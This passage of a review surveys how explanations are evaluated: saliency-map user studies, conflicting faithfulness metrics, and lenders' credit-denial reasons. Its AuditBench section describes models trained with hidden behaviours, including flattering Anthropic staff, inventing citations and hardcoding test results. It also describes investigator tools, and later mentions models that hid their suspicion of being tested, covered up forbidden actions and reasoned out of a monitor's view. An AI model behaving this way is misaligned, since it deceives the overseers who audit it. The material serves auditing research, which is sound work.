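Developers also have to choose between models. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave people with some machine learning experience two networks meant to detect buses and trains. One had learned from correct labels, and the other from cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses and trains. Participants studied 32 examples, then said which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer.

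Some participants saw saliency maps only with the examples, and others saw them with the test questions as well. Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps, the researchers used artificial "oracle" maps drawn by simple rules. In the first task, the difference between the two networks' oracle maps always revealed the right answer.

| Maps | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
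| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the maps made a statistically significant difference. The study had only 43 people across the seven groups, and each figure has a margin of error of around 10 points, so it could have missed a useful improvement. The result for the oracle maps is still informative, because these maps contained the answer and few participants worked out how to read them. One participant, for example, thought a network was looking for "long horizontal smears".

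Im and colleagues say that explanations nonetheless helped people describe the models. The oracle maps did so in the first task, where 5 of the 12 people who had them mentioned that one network mistook cars for buses, compared with 1 of 6 who had no maps. But in the blur task, people with maps were less likely to notice the simplest pattern, which was that blurring never changed the answer when the network had found no bus or train. Five of the six people without maps noticed this, compared with only 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The maps may have drawn attention to single images and away from a pattern across many of them.

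Developers may do better when they can search many explanations at once. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 practitioners look for faults in a model that classifies bird species. Their interface offered saliency maps and summaries across whole classes, such as how often the network used a cactus to recognise the Gila woodpecker, a desert bird. Such a summary could reveal a fault that a handful of single explanations would not show. Two-thirds of the practitioners succeeded, but some saw faults that weren't there because they took the explanations as support for what they already believed. All 18 used the interface, so the study doesn't show how many would have succeeded without it.

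### Hidden behaviours in language models

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a shared collection of deliberately faulty models, and warned that results from the existing tests might not carry over to real models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built such a collection of language models. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and others include inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests. They made four models with each behaviour, 56 in all, and none readily admits to its behaviour when asked.

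The investigator was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under study, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and a classifier counted the investigation as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
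|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the investigator began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, another auditing system | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools only change how the investigator prompts the model. Tools that read or change a model's internal activity helped on some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, which had learned its behaviours from documents describing them. On a comparable group that had learned from example conversations, success stayed at about 34%. These tools lowered the success rate by 3 or 4 percentage points on the versions that were more resistant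 to questioning.

The 58.0% figure also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Letting a model continue raw text succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviours from documents, presumably because they reproduced the kind of text they had studied. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. All the rates overstate how well a real auditor would do, because the test allowed ten guesses and an auditor would still have to find out which one was right.

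### From evidence to a finding

Some tools that produced good evidence in separate tests did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it.

The investigator never tried plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When a helper model wrote varied openings automatically, the technique became the most successful of all.

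Tools could also distract the investigator. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as in runs without them, and in half of the runs with summaries it used its questions to ask about ideas from them. The tool meant to increase honesty made models report faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

The third difficulty was forming the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder gave the investigator a good clue, active units for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The tool's evidence was more helpful with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Given units related to regulation and criticism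 of government, the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, though two of the prompting tools led to 15 successes.

In AuditBench, the investigator has to come up with a hypothesis, which it can then test by questioning the model. This differs from CHIVE, where the predictor already had a hypothesis to judge and interpretability tools still failed to improve its predictions. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence. The size of the gap therefore depends on the investigator as well as the tools.

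### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planting a fault in a model gives researchers a known answer to score against, but a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model for one narrow purpose changes a small and readable part of its internal activity. A fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be spread more widely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that comparing the individual neurons of retrained models with those of the original versions helped an auditor identify hidden behaviours. This method suits planted faults particularly well because the researchers know which version is sound, whereas a model whose fault arose during its original training may have no sound version.

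Planted faults can also make the test harder. A model has other quirks that nobody planted, and an investigator who finds one gets no credit in AuditBench, although a real auditor would want to know about it.

The opposite approach is to look at natural faults that tools have already helped to explain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the model sometimes answered in Russian for no apparent reason. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, natural language autoencoders helped trace this to badly formatted training data. Auditors could confirm such an explanation by inspecting the data. In the same audit, the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned that the model suspected it was being tested in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never expressed the suspicion in writing. The rate was as high as 4% on ordinary conversations,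 so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence that the model suspected a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that investigators using these autoencoders also did better than those using other tools in a test on a deliberately misaligned model. The natural cases are more realistic than this test, but they include only the faults that the audit found. Nobody knows how many it missed, whereas researchers can estimate that number when they plant the faults themselves.

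### Use in laboratories

Two leading laboratories now judge interpretability research largely by its practical use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards solving specific safety problems, with experiments to measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on work likely to help within about 18 months.

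Explanations can help investigators find out what led a model to misbehave. Anthropic's models, for example, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators can treat a description of the model's internal activity as a lead, then edit the prompt and run the model again to test it, so a tool that is often wrong can still save them time.

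The other use is monitoring, which leaves less room for such checks. Lindsey says monitoring is urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs production monitors that draw on text descriptions of a model's internal activity, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

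## Do the tests agree, and do their scores predict help for users?

Suppose an applicant has all three marks and scores 0.9 in the loan model, and the lender could explain the denial as either "high debt" or "missed payment". A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, meaning the score falls a lot when the named feature is removed, and low sufficiency, meaning the score falls only a little when that feature alone is kept.

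| Explanation | Score without the feature | Comprehensiveness | Score with the feature alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.6 | **0.3** | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Missed payment | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | **0.3** |

High debt scores better on comprehensiveness, and the missed payment scores better on sufficiency. Every number in the table is correct, so more careful measurement would not remove the conflict. A lender could make either explanation look more faithful by choosing which measure to report.

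### How often measures conflict

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compared removal tests on a small image classifier, using four explanation methods and an edge detector, which ignores the classifier. When they deleted the highest-ranked pixels first, the best methods were SHAP and one that multiplies the gradient by the input. When they deleted the lowest-ranked pixels first, a good ranking should have made the classifier's score fall slowly. On this test, the gradient-times-input method came last and the edge detector was among the best. An edge detector ranks large areas of plain colour lowest, and changing those areas lowers the classifier's score only a little.

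The researchers also treated each image as a judge that ranks the methods, and calculated how well the judges agreed:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The highest α was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Low agreement does not prove that a measure is faulty, because one method may explain pictures of frogs better and another pictures of ships. A stronger sign of a fault is that the scores changed when Tomsett and colleagues filled the deleted pixels with random colours instead of the average colour. The new scores had a correlation of only 0.57 to 0.77 with the old ones, and the order of the methods changed. They present these results as an illustration from one model, not a general rule.

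Measures for written explanations conflict too. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two of them to language models' explanations of their own answers. In the first, the model rewrites its explanation to support a different answer, and the original counts as faithful if the model then switches to that answer. The second averages three tests: a similar rewriting test, a test of whether the explanation contains enough information to answer questions about it, and a test of whether the model notices when key words are missing. The two measures gave opposite verdicts on 48.3% of explanations for ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, and on 50.4% across six datasets, which is about as often as two coin tosses differ.

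Part of this conflict comes from the researchers' choice of cut-off. The averaged measure has no natural one, so they counted scores at or above the 75th percentile as faithful. Of 310 ECQA explanations per model, an average of 104 passed only the averaged measure and 46 passed only the rewriting test. The averaged measure therefore passed 58 more explanations than the rewriting test, and that many conflicts (19% of explanations) would occur even if both measures ranked the explanations identically. The other 92 conflicts (30%) reflect differences in how the measures rank the explanations.

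In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to score well on one measure and then checked their scores on the others. Four of the measures alter the model's written reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it. Training that raised the score on one of these four also raised the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on another, compared with about 36 expected by chance. Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, probably because a model scores well on the mistake test by changing its answer when its reasoning changes, but scores well on the paraphrasing test by keeping the same answer.

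Sun and colleagues had more success with a measure of whether a model's answer changes after the model is made to unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step. Training on this measure improved the scores based on altered or attributed text in 47 of 55 cases, excluding one training run.

The unlearning test can also contradict the planted-hint test. Zaman and Srivastava applied the unlearning test to reasoning from Llama 3.2 3B that did not mention an influential hint. In at least half of the texts they could evaluate, removing one of the steps from the model's knowledge changed its answer. However, a text needs only one such step to pass, so longer reasoning has more chances to pass.

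### Different claims about the model

These conflicts could mean that some measures are faulty or that they test different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue mainly for the second view. They point out that an explanation such as "missed payment" is ambiguous as a claim about the model. It could mean that the score would be lower without the missed payment, which is false in the loan model, or that the missed payment was enough for a denial, which is true.

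Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures in one form:

faithfulness = A over ω of [ ℓ(ω) ]

Here ω is a comparison between the original input and a changed one, ℓ(ω) is the mark the explanation gets for that comparison, and A combines the marks, usually by averaging. Writing the measures this way makes it easier to see which claim each one tests.

| Claim | Measures that test it |
|---|---|
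| The attributions predict how much the output will change | Infidelity |
| The output falls when someone removes the named features | Comprehensiveness; deleting top-ranked features in order |
| The named features keep the output high by themselves | Sufficiency; restoring top-ranked features in order |

This account explains the conflict over the loan well. It is less convincing for Tomsett and colleagues' replacement colours, because both versions of that test concern the same claim. Shanklin and colleagues accept that choices like this one may sometimes introduce measurement error. Their form also covers only comparisons between inputs to a fixed model, so it leaves out tests that retrain the model.

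If they are right, a tester has to decide what the explanation should tell its reader before choosing a measure. They try this out on the notices US lenders send when refusing credit.

### Reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that denies credit must state its "principal reasons" under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and its implementing regulation. The regulation's official interpretation requires these reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender may not omit a factor that was a principal reason. In 2025 the regulator withdrew its guidance on applying this duty to complex algorithms, but the duty remains.

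Under the rules, lenders can choose how to identify the factors that counted against an applicant, and they don't have to explain how or why those factors did. The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The law therefore requires a faithful explanation but doesn't specify how to measure faithfulness.

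Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Use SHAP to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

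They argue that the reference profile should be close to the approval line, because a notice is meant to show applicants where they fell short. The procedure allows this, but the Wells Fargo researchers used a much more favourable profile in their illustration.

Using SHAP is harder to justify. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. SHAP assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice that gives two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would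 give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would solve that problem but create another. In the loan model, the missed payment and the collections notice would each get zero. SHAP also does badly in this case. A refusal notice with two reasons would name high debt and one of the other two factors, and an applicant who corrected both named factors would still score 0.6 and be refused.

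The first step of the procedure, grouping the features, could prevent this. If the lender grouped the missed payment and the collections notice as "payment history", that factor would get the largest share of the credit, and clearing it would get the applicant the loan. How the lender groups the features can therefore matter as much as how it divides the credit among them.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices supports using a reference point near the approval line but does not settle how to rank factors that act together. Their approach leaves fewer measures to choose from, but a lender could still pick the defensible method that gives the less awkward reasons.

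### Testing the measures on known answers

Even a measure aimed at the right claim can test it badly. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) checked several measures on explanations whose faithfulness they had tried to set in advance. They gave one copy of a language model the false information that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first copy but not the second.

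A measure succeeds on a pair of explanations if it scores the faithful one higher, so guessing succeeds half the time. The table shows the success rates of five measures on fact-checking questions like this one, and the range of those rates across four tasks and two models.

| Measure | Fact-checking, Qwen 2.5 7B | Fact-checking, Gemma 2 9B | Range over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 75.2% | 41.6% | 28.6–75.2% |
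| Replace the reasoning with dots | 82.4% | 28.0% | 26.6–82.4% |
| Insert a mistake | 49.3% | 40.5% | 40.5–59.9% |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 56.1% | 56.3% | 50.9–60.9% |
| Compare SHAP values for the answer and the explanation | 55.9% | 59.8% | 31.8–93.9% |

Paraphrasing was the most consistent measure. It beat 50% all eight times, but only five results were statistically significant. On the same task, the success rate for dots was 82.4% on one model and 28.0% on the other. The measure and its claim were the same for both models, so a difference in claims can't easily explain the gap. This is some of the best evidence that certain measures are unreliable even for their own purpose.

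Two measures that give only yes-or-no results, including a version of simulatability, succeeded less than 8% of the time. Such measures often give both explanations the same result, and Zaman and Srivastava's formula counts a tie as a failure, so the low success rates do not mean that the measures usually scored the wrong explanation higher. When Zaman and Srivastava turned the dots measure into a yes-or-no test, its success rate on Qwen fell from 82.4% to 0.8%.

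The intended answers were also not always certain, because Zaman and Srivastava mostly supplied the false information in the prompt, and a model may not use it. They checked this by measuring whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on the fact-checking questions, but less than half the time on a task about analogies, so the fact-checking results deserve the most weight.

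Testers may not need to measure comprehensiveness or sufficiency if they plant a cause in the training data. In an experiment from *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers gave reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A model learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of the total attention weight, little more than their 7.9% share of the words, which showed that the attention weights were a poor explanation.

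### Scores and human performance

Even an accurate measure of faithfulness may not predict whether an explanation helps anyone. Similarly, in AuditBench, good evidence from a tool did not always help the investigator.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) compared scores from a deletion test with how well people learned to predict a classifier's output. Participants studied up to 15 images with the classifier's labels, either with or without saliency maps, then predicted its labels for new images shown without maps. The analysis covered 723 people and three tasks, in which the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves (using the background), leaves from two plant families, or two kinds of fox. The usefulness score divides the accuracy of people who studied with maps by the accuracy of those who studied without them.

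| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Bold marks results significantly better than those with no map. The plain gradient was joint last of the six real methods for huskies and wolves but joint first for leaves, so a method's usefulness on one task is a poor guide to its usefulness on another.

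Colin and colleagues found that methods with better deletion scores were not more useful. If anything, they tended to be less useful, and some of the least useful methods had among the best scores. The comparison covered six methods and only two tasks on which maps helped, which is too little evidence to conclude that faithfulness makes maps less useful. But the results give developers no reason to choose maps for their users by deletion score.

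The researchers suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. A map that highlights the ears of both species does not show which ear shape matters. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But the three tasks differ in other ways, so similarity may not be the cause.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) ran an experiment closer to catching errors. They asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier's labels were right for a set of images, two-thirds of which were mislabeled. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation.

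| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on varied photographs | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The program that mapped the most prominent object had no access to the classifier, so its maps could be faithful to the classifier only by luck. They were still about as helpful as Grad-CAM's maps.

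Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores for the maps. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on the varied photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

However, the three scores measured how well a map matched a box that people had drawn around the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The researchers also calculated the correlations only on images the classifier had labelled correctly, so the correlations show how well the scores predicted whether people would accept a correct label. Neither this experiment nor Colin and colleagues' compared a faithfulness score with the error-catching rate, so it is still unclear whether faithfulness scores predict how well explanations help people catch errors, which is the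 question that matters most for oversight.

Dhaini and colleagues offer newer evidence, but they tested whether explanations help language models, not people. They put self-explanations into prompts as part of worked examples and measured the models' accuracy on new questions. Choosing the explanations with the highest faithfulness scores, by either measure, raised accuracy by only about 1 percentage point over a random choice. On ECQA, explanations with the lowest scores on the rewriting test raised accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 2.2 points for those with the highest scores.

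### Simulated users

Experiments with people are expensive, so *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes simulating users with an algorithm that receives the explanation and attempts the user's task. Such simulations may help researchers understand why a method fails. The readers who predicted the loan model's decisions by fixed rules were simulated users, and the same SHAP values looked better or worse depending on the rule.

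Language models can simulate users in place of fixed rules, but they may gain much more from explanations than people do, as they did in Hong and Roth's experiment. If a simulated user succeeds, the explanation contains the necessary information, but people may still not find it.

Failure is more informative, because if a capable program does no better with an explanation than without it, researchers have a reason to improve the explanation before they pay participants to test it. This screen works less well for overreliance, because persuasive wording that misleads people may have no effect on a program. To detect overreliance, a simulated user has to make the same mistakes as a real one, and the small models that Zhu and colleagues used as raters agreed only moderately with students.
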